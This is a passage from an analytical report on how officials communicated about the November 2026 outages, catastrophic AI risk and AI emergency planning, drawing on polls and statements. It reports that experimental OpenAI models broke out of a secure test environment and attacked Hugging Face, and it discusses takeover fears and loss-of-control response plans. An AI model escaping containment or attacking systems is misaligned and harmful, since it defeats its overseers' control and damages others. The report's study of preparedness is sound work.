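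Duffy and Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, then gave varying explanations. Matishak (2026), in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*, reports that Mullin said on television that AI may have been responsible, citing conversations with technology executives he did not name. On 18 November Mullin appeared before the House Homeland Security Committee with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Christopher Raia, the deputy director of the FBI. The table sorts their main statements, along with one from Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee.

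| Official | Statement | Type of reply |
|---|---|---|
| Mullin, on television | AI may have been responsible | Explaining, on thin evidence |
| Mullin, 17 and 18 November | 98 per cent sure that there was no hostile attack | Explaining, with no basis given for the number |
| Mullin, 18 November | Everyone can understand the fear online, "but there's no cause for it" | Close to validating, then dismissing |
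| Clayton, 18 November | The timing should raise questions, and people "should ask us these questions" | Validating |
| Clayton, 18 November | "Based on what we know today", these were separate failures tied to maintenance | Explaining |
| Raia, 18 November | The FBI had found no indication of malicious activity | Explaining |
| Warner, 17 November | The evidence so far pointed to rushed security fixes, but more investigation was needed | Explaining |

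Clayton came closest to the approach Sandman and Lanard recommend. He told people their suspicion was reasonable before he told them it was probably wrong, and he tied his conclusion to what officials knew that day. If investigators had found an intruder a month later, he could have said the evidence had changed. Mullin would have had more trouble, because he had told people there was no cause for their fear.

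Clayton was less forthcoming about the NSA. He linked its failure to software patching (installing fixes for flaws in existing programs) but did not tell Congress what the fault was. He may have had good reason, since the network carries classified communications. But listeners had to take his central claim on trust, whereas anyone could compare the FAA's account with its contractor's.

Two Democrats on the committee, Bennie Thompson and Dan Goldman, criticised the administration's response. Mullin rejected the complaint that the public was not getting clear answers, pointing out that more than 4,000 planes had landed without incident after the halt. That was a real achievement and reassuring about air safety, but it did not explain who or what had caused the halt. President Donald Trump had told reporters that he did not "take any responsibility" for it, according to *The Trump Administration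 Is Absolutely Flailing* (Tangermann, 2026). The public got much of the remaining information from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

Mullin also had to defend flying to a college football game in Louisiana on the Saturday, while travellers were still stuck in airports after the previous day's cancellations. He said he had planned the trip for weeks, and that cancelling it when the airspace was open might have suggested officials were unwilling to fly. This argument has some merit, because people do draw conclusions from what officials do. But the flight, like John Gummer's beefburger, was weak evidence of safety, since one uneventful journey on a government plane could not show whether the routers would fail again. Stranded travellers would probably also have paid more attention to the football game than to his willingness to fly.

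Warner's statement might have persuaded some people whom the administration could not. Huang found that in China a rebuttal could restore trust when it came from a well-known critic of the government, and Warner, a Democrat, was agreeing with a Republican administration that there was no sign of an attack. But Warner had his own interest in the failures, which he used to argue for his bill on AI safety testing and cybersecurity.

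### How sure the officials were

Mullin admitted some doubt by saying "98 per cent" instead of flatly denying foreign interference. LeClerc and Joslyn found that people made better decisions, and trusted the advice more, when it came with a probability. But their probabilities came from weather forecasts, and Mullin did not say how he had reached his. Taken literally, his figure left a 1 in 50 chance that a foreign adversary had just interfered with American air traffic, banks or intelligence networks, which would justify considerable alarm.

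It is also unclear what the number applied to. If Mullin was 98 per cent sure that each of five failures was not an attack, and the failures were independent, the chance that none was an attack would be only about 90 per cent. He probably meant that he was nearly certain, which he could have conveyed without false precision by saying, "I'm nearly certain, and the FBI is still checking."

Raia's statement that there was "no indication" of an attack was more careful, but its value depends on how hard the FBI had looked. Suppose investigators first put the chance of an attack at 10 per cent, and three days of work would uncover half of all attacks. Finding nothing in that time would lower the chance to about 5 per cent. If a month of work would uncover 95 per cent of attacks, finding nothing after a month would lower it to about 0.5 per cent. An official could say "no indication" at either point,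 but it would be far more reassuring after a month. Raia did help his listeners judge how hard the FBI had looked by saying that its cyber teams had been involved "from day one".

A specific cause is better evidence that there was no attack than a failed search for an intruder. L3Harris's description of the incompatible routers gave people a reason to think the halt would have happened without an attacker. It was also closer to the detailed, conclusive rebuttals that worked in Huang's surveys. But it came 17 days after the halt, when many people had presumably already made up their minds.

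### The rush to patch

AI tools have become very good at finding security flaws. Tangermann notes that the American AI company Anthropic reported using one of its models to find more than ten thousand flaws in existing software. Criminals and foreign governments can use similar tools to find the same flaws, so an organisation that learns of one has good reason to fix it quickly. Warner said this put "enormous pressure" on companies and agencies to install many fixes at once on systems not built for such rapid change.

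A patch can cause a failure because it changes a program that other programs depend on. Engineers therefore usually test it on a copy of the system, then install it on a few machines and watch for trouble before installing it everywhere. They may shorten these steps if they expect an attack within days. Steven Jackson, a professor of information science at Cornell University, told AFP, whose report Kitson reproduces, that it is hard to fix such systems without breaking something else, especially under time pressure. Clayton made a similar point to the committee about networks that combine equipment from several decades.

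Suppose each patch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious failure. A bank that installs 20 a month should expect one such failure about every four years. If it has to install 200 a month, it should expect one every five months, even if its engineers are as careful as before. The true increase could be larger, because patches can also interfere with one another. Twenty patches form 190 pairs and 200 patches form 19,900, so ten times as many patches create roughly a hundred times as many chances for two to clash.

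This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence that it caused the November failures is uneven. It does not seem to explain the biggest failure. L3Harris was installing the Arkansas router as part of a long-planned move from copper wire to fibre, which was already more than 70 per cent complete, and nobody has said that the router was a response to a flaw found by AI. The mechanism fits the NSA case better, given what Clayton said about patching, although the agency described the work as routine and did not mention AI. For the banks, Tangermann relies on a Washington Sun report that Wall Street executives had told Congress about hurried updates, and the fullest description in that report comes from an unnamed congressional official. IANS points out that neither the FAA's statement nor the NSA's establishes AI-driven updates as a shared cause. Warner called his assessment preliminary.

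Officials also used "separate" and "unconnected" in a confusing way. Two failures can be separate, in that neither caused the other and nobody planned them, and still have a common cause. If AI tools reveal a batch of flaws and hundreds of organisations rush to fix them, several may break their own systems in the same week. Clayton told the committee both that the failures were separate and that faster patching was to be expected across the economy. These statements are consistent, but someone who heard only the first would have missed the possible connection.

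The failures may also have had no common cause. In PBS News' *Why do people believe recent tech failures must be connected?* (2026), the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact attributed the suspicion partly to how brains and social media work. How suspicious a cluster should look depends on how often such failures usually occur. If newsworthy failures occur at random and average one every two weeks, the chance of five or more in a given week is about 1 in 6,000. If they average three a week, the chance is about 18 per cent.

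After flights stopped on the Friday, journalists had a reason to report failures they would normally have ignored. A few hours of poor service on an internal NSA network would hardly have made the news in October. The extra coverage therefore made the week look stranger than it was, though it can't explain the halt to flights, which was extraordinary.

### Ways of blaming AI

"AI caused the outages" can mean several things. An AI system could have attacked the networks by itself, or hackers could have used one. AI-written code could have failed because nobody understood how it fitted into the rest of the system, a danger that Kalle Lyytinen of Case Western Reserve University described to AFP. Companies could have had trouble adding AI products to old computers. *Markwayne Mullin Addresses Fears of a Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Mullin blamed roughly this problem. Or engineers could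 have made mistakes while repairing flaws that AI had found. Officials gave some evidence for repair mistakes and reported none for an attack.

Tangermann's headline announced that banks and the NSA had admitted AI caused the outages. According to the article itself, the systems had apparently failed because of updates meant to keep out hackers who use AI. On that account, AI was only an indirect cause. Someone who saw only the headline, as most people online do, could easily conclude that an AI system had attacked the banks or that officials had been hiding one.

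A flat statement that AI had nothing to do with the failures would also have been misleading, and risky. If a bank later reported that its failure came from a flaw discovered by AI and a hasty patch, people would remember the statement as a false denial. Wang and Huang's experiment gives some reason to expect that they would doubt the next denial too.

On 18 November an official could have said: "We have found no sign that a person or an AI system attacked any of these networks. A fault in a communications network stopped the flights, and we are looking closely at a new router. Companies are also installing security fixes faster than usual, because AI tools are finding more flaws, and sometimes a fix breaks something. We think that may have happened in some of these cases, but we haven't confirmed it for the banks. We'll publish what we learn about each failure." This statement takes half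 a minute to read aloud. Some headlines would still have blamed AI, but an official could have corrected them by quoting it.

Mullin, by contrast, raised the possibility on television that AI was responsible without explaining what he meant, so frightened viewers could assume the worst. Two or three days later, he told people they had no reason to be afraid.

### What the polls found

Rasmussen Reports surveyed 1,050 likely voters on 18, 19 and 22 November for *Tech Troubles*. Forty-six per cent believed the problems were part of a coordinated cyberattack on American infrastructure, 28 per cent thought they were just a coincidence and 26 per cent were not sure. The margin of error was 3 percentage points, so belief in an attack was clearly more common than belief in coincidence.

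Rasmussen began interviewing on the day of the hearing, after Mullin had told reporters that he was 98 per cent certain. Nobody can tell from this poll whether the denials failed, because it has no earlier baseline. Belief in an attack might have been 60 per cent on the Monday and fallen when people heard Clayton, or it might have been 30 per cent and risen when Mullin brought up AI. Many respondents may not have heard either man, since few voters watch committee hearings. Others may have heard the denials and discounted them because they generally distrust federal information.

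The answers offered may also have affected the result. Someone who accepted the patching explanation would not have blamed an attack, or quite a coincidence, and might have joined the 26 per cent who were not sure. An option such as "separate technical failures" would probably have drawn people from all three groups.

YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026) describes a poll taken for the Economist between 20 and 23 November. Two-thirds of Americans thought major failures had recently been more frequent than usual, and 65 per cent were very or somewhat worried about major cyberattacks on the country's computer systems, including 27 per cent who were very worried.

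These answers do not measure distrust, because a person could believe everything Clayton said and still worry about cyberattacks. He also told the committee that hostile actors were using better technology to scan for weaknesses. By Lanard's standard, that the public should be as frightened as the experts, some worry was appropriate. The Economist/YouGov (2026) also asked 1,623 citizens how much confidence they had in the FAA and the Department of Homeland Security. Pollsters who repeat those questions after the next big failure can compare the new answers with these.

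Both polls ended before L3Harris and Bedford gave their fuller accounts of the router, so neither poll can show whether a specific explanation changed anyone's mind. Researchers could have tested the statements more directly with a survey experiment, showing Clayton's words to some people, Mullin's to others and neither to a third group. They could also have asked whether people would follow an instruction in a real attack, such as to stop using a banking app, which would matter more than their opinion of the last failure.

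There is little evidence about how people behaved. Tangermann reports that anxious shoppers were panic-buying essentials and raising sales at Costco, a chain of warehouse shops, but this rests on the judgement of financial analysts. Many Americans were also shopping for Thanksgiving, which was less than two weeks away. Those who bought extra water or tinned food because of the outages were taking a cheap precaution against a danger that officials had not completely ruled out, which is not panic in Quarantelli's sense.

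### The New Jersey drones of 2024

Two years earlier, federal agencies had faced a similar suspicion, with more dangerous results. From mid-November 2024, people in New Jersey reported large drones flying at night, and one congressman claimed they came from an Iranian "mothership" off the coast, which the Pentagon denied. On 12 December, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security said they had no evidence of a threat to public safety or of foreign involvement. Four days later, in a joint statement with the FAA and the Defense Department, they said the FBI had received more than 5,000 reports, which had yielded about 100 leads. The agencies attributed the sightings to lawful drones flown by companies, hobbyists and police, and to planes, helicopters and stars mistaken for drones.

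This was a good explanation, but other messages seemed to conflict with it. That same week the FAA banned drones over parts of New Jersey, which was a sensible precaution around power stations and similar sites but seemed inconsistent with the statement that there was no threat. Donald Trump, then president-elect, suggested that the government knew more than it was admitting and wrote: "Let the public know, and now. Otherwise, shoot them down!!!" On 28 January 2025 his press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that the FAA had authorised the drones "for research and various other reasons", that many others belonged to hobbyists, and that "this was not the enemy". Her statement sounded like a disclosure, so anyone who had suspected a cover-up could have taken it as proof of one. Most of it repeated what the agencies had said in December about lawful drones. She did not say what the research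 was or mention the planes and stars.

By then, some people had acted on their suspicions. In December the FBI's Newark office and the state police warned that people were pointing lasers at what they took for drones and hitting the pilots of ordinary aircraft in the eyes. The agencies also feared that someone would open fire. A dazzled pilot can lose control during a landing, so people trying to defend themselves against drones that were often not there were endangering passengers. Nobody knows whether a better statement from Washington would have stopped them. But officials could have asked people not to aim anything at the lights without first convincing them what the lights were.

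## What the American and British governments have said about catastrophic AI risk

Some people fear that AI systems will one day escape human control and kill people on a huge scale. Experts disagree about how likely that is, and no investigation can rule it out, whereas after the November outages investigators could look for a faulty router. In under ten weeks in autumn 2026, President Trump called the fear a hoax, created a task force on AI, said he didn't mind guardrails and then opposed "robust regulation". Three years earlier, a British prime minister had described the same danger in detail and told people not to lose sleep over it.

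### Trump's statements in autumn 2026

In July 2026 experimental models at OpenAI broke out of their secure test environment, reached the internet and together attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store code. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also called for restraint.

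Trump replied on the Monday that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a hoax, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), an Associated Press report. He compared the fear to warnings about climate change and to the investigation into his links with Russia, and called opponents of AI "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers", according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). The same day, he told a technology conference by phone that "the robots will not be taking over", as Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster*.

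This was plain dismissal, and the promise about robots was over-reassurance, since nobody has strong enough evidence for it. "All other things bad" also covered much more than human extinction, and seemed to include attacks like the one on Hugging Face, which had already happened.

Calling something a hoax also accuses someone of lying. In Schiff and colleagues' experiments, politicians gained support by blaming their opponents for a damaging written story, so the accusation may have helped Trump with some people. But those politicians were denying their own past remarks, so the result may not apply to Trump's denial of a future danger that many of his own voters fear.

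A week later he again said that robots would not be attacking people any time soon, according to *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026) in Raw Story, a left-leaning news site. By then his government was preparing to act on AI. Stan (2026) had written about an "AI Force" on 20 September, in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*. On 4 October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported.

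In early November Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, two days after the run of outages ended, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. But he added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

These statements are all consistent with the view that extinction is a fantasy, that hackers with AI are a real problem, and that light rules would deal with them. Trump may have meant this all along, but in September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Anyone who believed him would have been puzzled to hear three weeks later that AI needed a task force under the country's top intelligence official.

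The British government behaved similarly over BSE, taking precautions against a danger that ministers mostly denied in public. Unlike the ministers, Trump softened his statements within two months, before any disaster forced him to. Sandman would probably say this limits the damage to Trump's credibility.

### The administration's reasons

Trump's main argument is that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the dangerous systems will still arrive, perhaps a few months later, and a rival government will control them. This is a serious objection to the United States slowing down alone. Altman answered that competition could not justify recklessness, and he asked the government to help with international coordination. Chinese officials were also worried about AI. The day before Trump's posts, China's spy chief warned that AI endangered national security, though he was mostly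 concerned about foreign powers using it against China.

The administration also distrusts the people giving the warnings. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, has described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. He and his podcast co-hosts suggested that September's alarm was a coordinated campaign tied to the election and to growing competition from open-source AI, which anyone can download and run. Established companies might indeed welcome rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

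Many Americans share this suspicion. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,690 adults about regulations that the AI industry had proposed. Forty-three per cent thought the companies had designed them mainly to benefit themselves, 9 per cent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, and 15 per cent saw both motives equally. The rest were unsure.

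A company can have selfish reasons for giving a true warning. Trump himself asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules would ruin the companies, self-interest is a poor explanation for why their leaders want them. And OpenAI's models did attack Hugging Face, regardless of why anyone talked about it afterwards.

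Trump's claim that a strong president is guardrail enough has some merit. He said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and the government had temporarily banned one of the company's advanced models. A president can take such steps much faster than Congress can pass a law, but this protection depends on who is president and what that person believes about the danger.

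The administration expects large economic benefits from AI. Investors seemed to agree that a slowdown would be costly, since share prices fell when the companies called for one. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also thinks the alarm is excessive, although his company would lose sales in a slowdown.

These are mostly reasons against strict regulation. They would hold even if Trump had said the danger was real but uncertain, so he did not need to call it a hoax to defend his policy. He might have done so because a hoax is easier to explain than a trade-off, particularly two months before an election.

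### Britain from Sunak to Labour

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, gave a speech on AI in London on 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted the first international summit on AI safety. He said that AI could make it easier to build chemical and biological weapons and that, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control of it completely. He quoted a statement by hundreds of experts that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

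He then said that this was not a risk people "need to be losing sleep over right now". He said he did not want to be alarmist, and noted that some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that the consequences would be so serious that the government should prepare. He published the government's assessment of the risks and announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, so that companies would not be the only ones checking their own work. He also said that Britain would not rush to regulate.

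Most of this was explanation. The remark about sleep tells people how to feel and could seem dismissive on its own, but it came with an explanation of the danger and of how experts disagree. It is also somewhat practical advice, because someone losing sleep in Britain can do nothing about a model in California. The remark is harder to defend by Lanard's standard that the public should be as frightened as the experts, since some of the experts quoted just before it were frightened.

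The qualification "right now" was useful because Sunak's successors could say that the danger had grown without contradicting him. But it also suggests that somebody will tell people when the situation changes. If ministers say nothing for years, the public may assume that the 2023 reassurance still applies.

The Labour government elected in July 2024 has put much more emphasis on opportunity. In its first legislative programme, it promised to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it had introduced no bill to do so by the end of 2025. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, focused mainly on computing power, economic growth and better public services. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said Britain would test and understand AI before regulating it. In February 2025, the government renamed Sunak's institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle,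 the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks.

The British government kept the institute that studies catastrophic risks, while ministers talked mostly about other things. Unlike Trump, the ministers have not denied the danger, so they can't be caught in a false denial. They might still face a complaint like the one against the BSE ministers, who never told the public that human infection had come to look more likely. Ministers can reply that the institute publishes much of its research, but few people read technical evaluations.

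The American administration had expressed a similar emphasis more bluntly before Trump's posts. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit's declaration.

### What people fear and whom they trust

Three American surveys from 2026 gave fairly consistent results. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March, before the summer's attack.

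| Survey | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so or not at all 25% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Which concerns you more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming it? | Humans 52%, agents 33% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | A lot or some 24%, not so much or none 74% |
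| Quinnipiac University Poll | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| Labow | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too fast 64%, too slowly 8% |
| Labow | Which party do you trust to do a better job of handling AI? | Democrats 23%, Republicans 21%, neither 39% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | How much has the government done to regulate AI? | Too little 65% |

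The table shortens the questions, but some of the original wording matters. Because one question said "potentially threaten", even a person who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could reasonably be somewhat concerned. The 38 per cent who were very concerned are a better measure of real fear. The question on safety standards mentioned one drawback, slower development, and 86 per cent still said yes. It did not mention China, and fewer people might have agreed if it had.

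Competing with China seems to matter less to the public than to Trump, though. According to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers about human control.

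Americans have no obvious institution to trust with governing AI. They distrust the AI companies' leaders, and more of them trust neither political party on AI than trust either one. When Verasight asked about the government and Anthropic, 30 per cent trusted the government and 14 per cent trusted the company. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos finding that most voters thought neither the administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough. In 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In the United States, 44 per cent said yes and 47 per cent said no, while the median share saying yes across the countries was 55 per cent.

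### Trust in federal information

Washington's statements about AI also reach a public that generally distrusts federal information. Fortune's *Six in 10 Americans don't trust what the federal government tells them* (2026) describes another AP-NORC poll, published five days before Trump's posts. About six in ten adults said they trusted federal information "only a little" or "not at all" on each of several subjects: the environment, foreign affairs, elections and politics, abortion, and immigration. Distrust had risen at least slightly since 2019 on nearly every subject in the survey, including education, where it rose from 37 to 53 per cent.

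The distrust depends heavily on who is president. Republicans trusted federal information less while Joe Biden was in office and more once Donald Trump returned, and Democrats did the opposite. About 60 per cent of Democrats now have low trust in federal information about crime, compared with 32 per cent of Republicans. The gap is much wider than in Trump's first term. Independents lost trust under Biden and have not regained it.

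If AI follows the same pattern, a reassurance from this administration will mostly persuade Republicans, who are already less worried. In an Economist/YouGov poll taken a few days after the "hoax" posts, 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). A warning from the administration could be more persuasive because it would be unexpected, as the critics' rebuttals were in Huang's surveys, though many Democrats might suspect a motive.

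Vaccines were the only subject in the AP-NORC poll without a large partisan gap. About six in ten Democrats, Republicans and independents had little trust in what the government said about vaccines. The government recently changed much of its vaccine advice, and it may have lost Democrats' trust without regaining that of Republicans who disliked the old advice. If so, officials cannot count on reversing a message to restore trust among the people who objected to it. An administration that went from calling AI risk a "hoax" to warning gravely about it might likewise fail to regain the trust of people who objected to its first message.

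### Whether the "hoax" remark changed opinion

Polls taken before and after 14 September cannot isolate the effect of Trump's remark. Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's daily lives. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share expecting more harm rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026. It was 53 per cent in late September. Opinion hardly moved between the last two polls, even though the Hugging Face attack, the companies' warnings and Trump's posts all came in between. Trump may have offset some of the alarm, or none of these events may have affected what people expect from AI in daily life.

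YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity, the fear that Trump was dismissing. By September 2026, the figures were 61 per cent for liberals and 44 per cent for conservatives. Trump's hostility to the subject might have kept conservatives from becoming more worried, but his one day of posts cannot have been the cause, because the gap had three years to open.

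On 15 September, Rothschild (2026) reported in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* that voters in a New York Times/Siena poll trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI. Two weeks later, an AP-NORC poll had Democrats ahead by two points. The difference between the polls isn't good evidence that the remark cost Republicans their lead, because AP-NORC interviewed all adults, not just voters, and offered "neither" as an answer. Its two-point gap is also well within the margin of error.

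Even two well-matched polls might have missed a real effect. AP-NORC's margin of error was 2.9 points, so the margin for a change between two such polls is about 4.1 points. If half the country heard the remark and it changed the minds of one in fifteen of them, the total would move by 3.3 points, which pollsters could not tell from chance.

The remark evidently did not persuade most Republicans that AI was harmless. Ten days later, 54 per cent of them still told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) reports that more than a dozen Republican members of Congress told the broadcaster MS NOW that they took the risks seriously. Voters therefore heard other Republicans disagree, which probably weakened the remark's effect. Among all adults, 67 per cent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but it is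 unclear how many did so because of the remark.

As a rough comparison, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes concern rising in Britain around the time of the same warnings. Worry about AI could grow without a leader calling it a hoax, so rising concern in America is not evidence that Trump's dismissal backfired.

An experiment could separate the effect of the remark from the effect of the events around it. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments with 10,800 people, some of whom read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI. The headlines made readers more concerned about catastrophe, and no less concerned about immediate harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. So a few lines of text can raise this fear, at least briefly. But the study did not test official statements or trust in the government.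 To test those, researchers could show some people Trump's September post, others his November remark about guardrails and others Sunak's explanation. They could then describe a serious AI incident and ask all the participants whether they would follow an official instruction.

### Benefits or rules

People who want the public to trust AI disagree about how to achieve this. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, argues that people will trust AI as they use it and see it improve their lives, for example through faster medical diagnosis. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, puts more weight on laws that a regulator can enforce. The Blair institute also wants sensible regulation, but the two institutes' priorities would lead a government to spend its effort differently.

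The Blair institute's best evidence comes from a 2025 survey it ran with the pollster Ipsos. Among British adults, 56 per cent of those who had never used AI saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26 per cent of those who used it every week. People who think AI is dangerous are presumably less likely to use it, so at least part of the gap must come from who chooses to try it.

If using AI caused the whole difference between users and non-users, wider use should make the public less worried. For example, if weekly users rose from 30 to 50 per cent of adults and everyone else was a non-user, the share seeing a risk would fall from 47 to 41 per cent. But in the year to March 2026, while AI was spreading quickly, the share of Americans expecting it to do more harm than good in daily life rose by 11 points. In the March poll, 51 per cent said they used AI for research, but only 21 per cent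 thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time, which had barely changed in a year (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Wider use may have slowed the rise in worry, but it did not prevent it.

Familiarity with chatbots is even less relevant to catastrophic risk. Someone who has used one safely every day for a year knows it can write decent emails, but has learned almost nothing about whether a company can contain an experimental model they have never seen, like those that attacked Hugging Face. If anything, a very capable chatbot might make the warnings more believable.

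The case for rules is based on what people say they want. In a British survey published by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes in 2025, 72 per cent said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent about two years earlier. About 88 per cent thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of a product that posed a serious risk. In the United States, supporters of both parties gave similar answers about safety standards.

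These surveys show that people want rules, but not that having rules in force makes people trust AI or the government more. People can also be wrong about what would reassure them, as Wegwarth and colleagues' survey of hesitant Germans suggests. Many Americans also distrust the government that would have to enforce the rules, which may be why "independent" safety standards are so popular.

In Pew's survey, only 22 per cent of Greeks trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, half the American figure, although the European Union had passed a comprehensive AI law and the United States had not. Most of the law's requirements had yet to take effect, so this is not a fair test of the law's effect on trust. But in Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues' experiment, Greeks also trusted their radiation authorities less than Germans trusted theirs, which suggests that people judge a new regulator largely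 by what they already think of the state.

The evidence for rules is still somewhat better than the evidence for benefits, at least where catastrophic risk is concerned. Rules can make companies and officials more deserving of trust, even if trust is slow to rise in polls, because an independent tester might find a dangerous flaw before a model escapes. A minister who tells people not to lose sleep could also cite the tests, saying which models the testers had examined, what they had found and which models they had not been allowed to see.

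## Plans for speaking to the public in an AI emergency

Testing might prevent some AI emergencies, but if one happens, somebody will have to tell the public, perhaps within hours. Most plans drafted in 2025 and 2026 concern how governments would learn of an emergency and stop it. Few settle who would speak to the public.

### Who would speak, on what evidence and how soon

Plans for AI emergencies mostly concern a loss of control, in which people can no longer adequately restrain an AI system that acts by itself. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers rehearse their emergency procedures, that governments consider making incident reports compulsory,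 and that AI companies' employees have safe channels for raising concerns. None of the recommendations in its summary deals with informing the public.

Other planners have also concentrated on officials. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, emphasised making policymakers aware of the risks and responding quickly. RAND also ran crisis exercises about an imagined robot insurgency, and *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants wished they had had a detailed response plan before the crisis hit.

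Without an agreed trigger, officials may still be arguing about whether there is an emergency while the public waits. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, says in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) that policymakers have no shared, usable definition of "loss of control". *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) says that disagreement over whether a threshold has been crossed can block coordinated action. It recommends planning around what a government must be able to do, because defining those capabilities is easier than comparing risks. This approach suits public communication because a government doesn't need to know which emergency will come to choose a spokesperson and set up a channel people can verify.

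The United States has had a plan for serious cyberattacks since President Barack Obama signed a directive in 2016. The FBI would investigate, the Department of Homeland Security would help victims repair their systems, and the director of national intelligence would coordinate intelligence. A joint group would keep public statements consistent. Mullin, Clayton and Raia represented these three bodies after the November outages, and they did not sound well coordinated.

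The directive set no deadline for speaking and told officials to coordinate any public statement with the affected organisation where possible. That is fair when that organisation is a hospital robbed by hackers. In an AI emergency, though, it might be the developer whose model did the damage, and the developer would have a strong reason to ask for milder wording.

Three major proposals in Congress would give officials more evidence. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, so officials could cite the government's own test results. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent organisations for testing.

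Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. Until then, the secretary might have to rely largely on the company's own evidence when halting a model. If the government shut down a chatbot that millions of people use, they would want to know why within minutes, so the secretary would need a public statement ready along with the order. The sponsors promise incident reporting and more transparency from companies in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), but they do not name anyone who would tell the public about an incident. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also required developers to report serious incidents promptly, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill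 to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

Reporting deadlines can be long. California's 2025 law on advanced AI gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to tell an authority if people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Officials may then take more time to tell anyone else.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each government would tell the other. EconoTimes reported in *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) that the two governments were still developing the channel in mid-November. Nothing announced so far covers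 what they would tell their citizens after a warning. Suppose Beijing privately warned Washington that a Chinese model had escaped. If a reporter then asked about a rumour of the escape, an official who denied it to protect the channel would risk saying something false.

Chinese law is clearer about who speaks. Governments issue early warnings in four colours, from blue to red, and must publish accurate and timely information about emergencies. This duty did not stop Chinese officials from over-reassuring people about the new coronavirus in early 2020. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes a system with four phases: prevention, monitoring and early warning, response, and recovery. A national standards committee has adopted a similar framework for AI.

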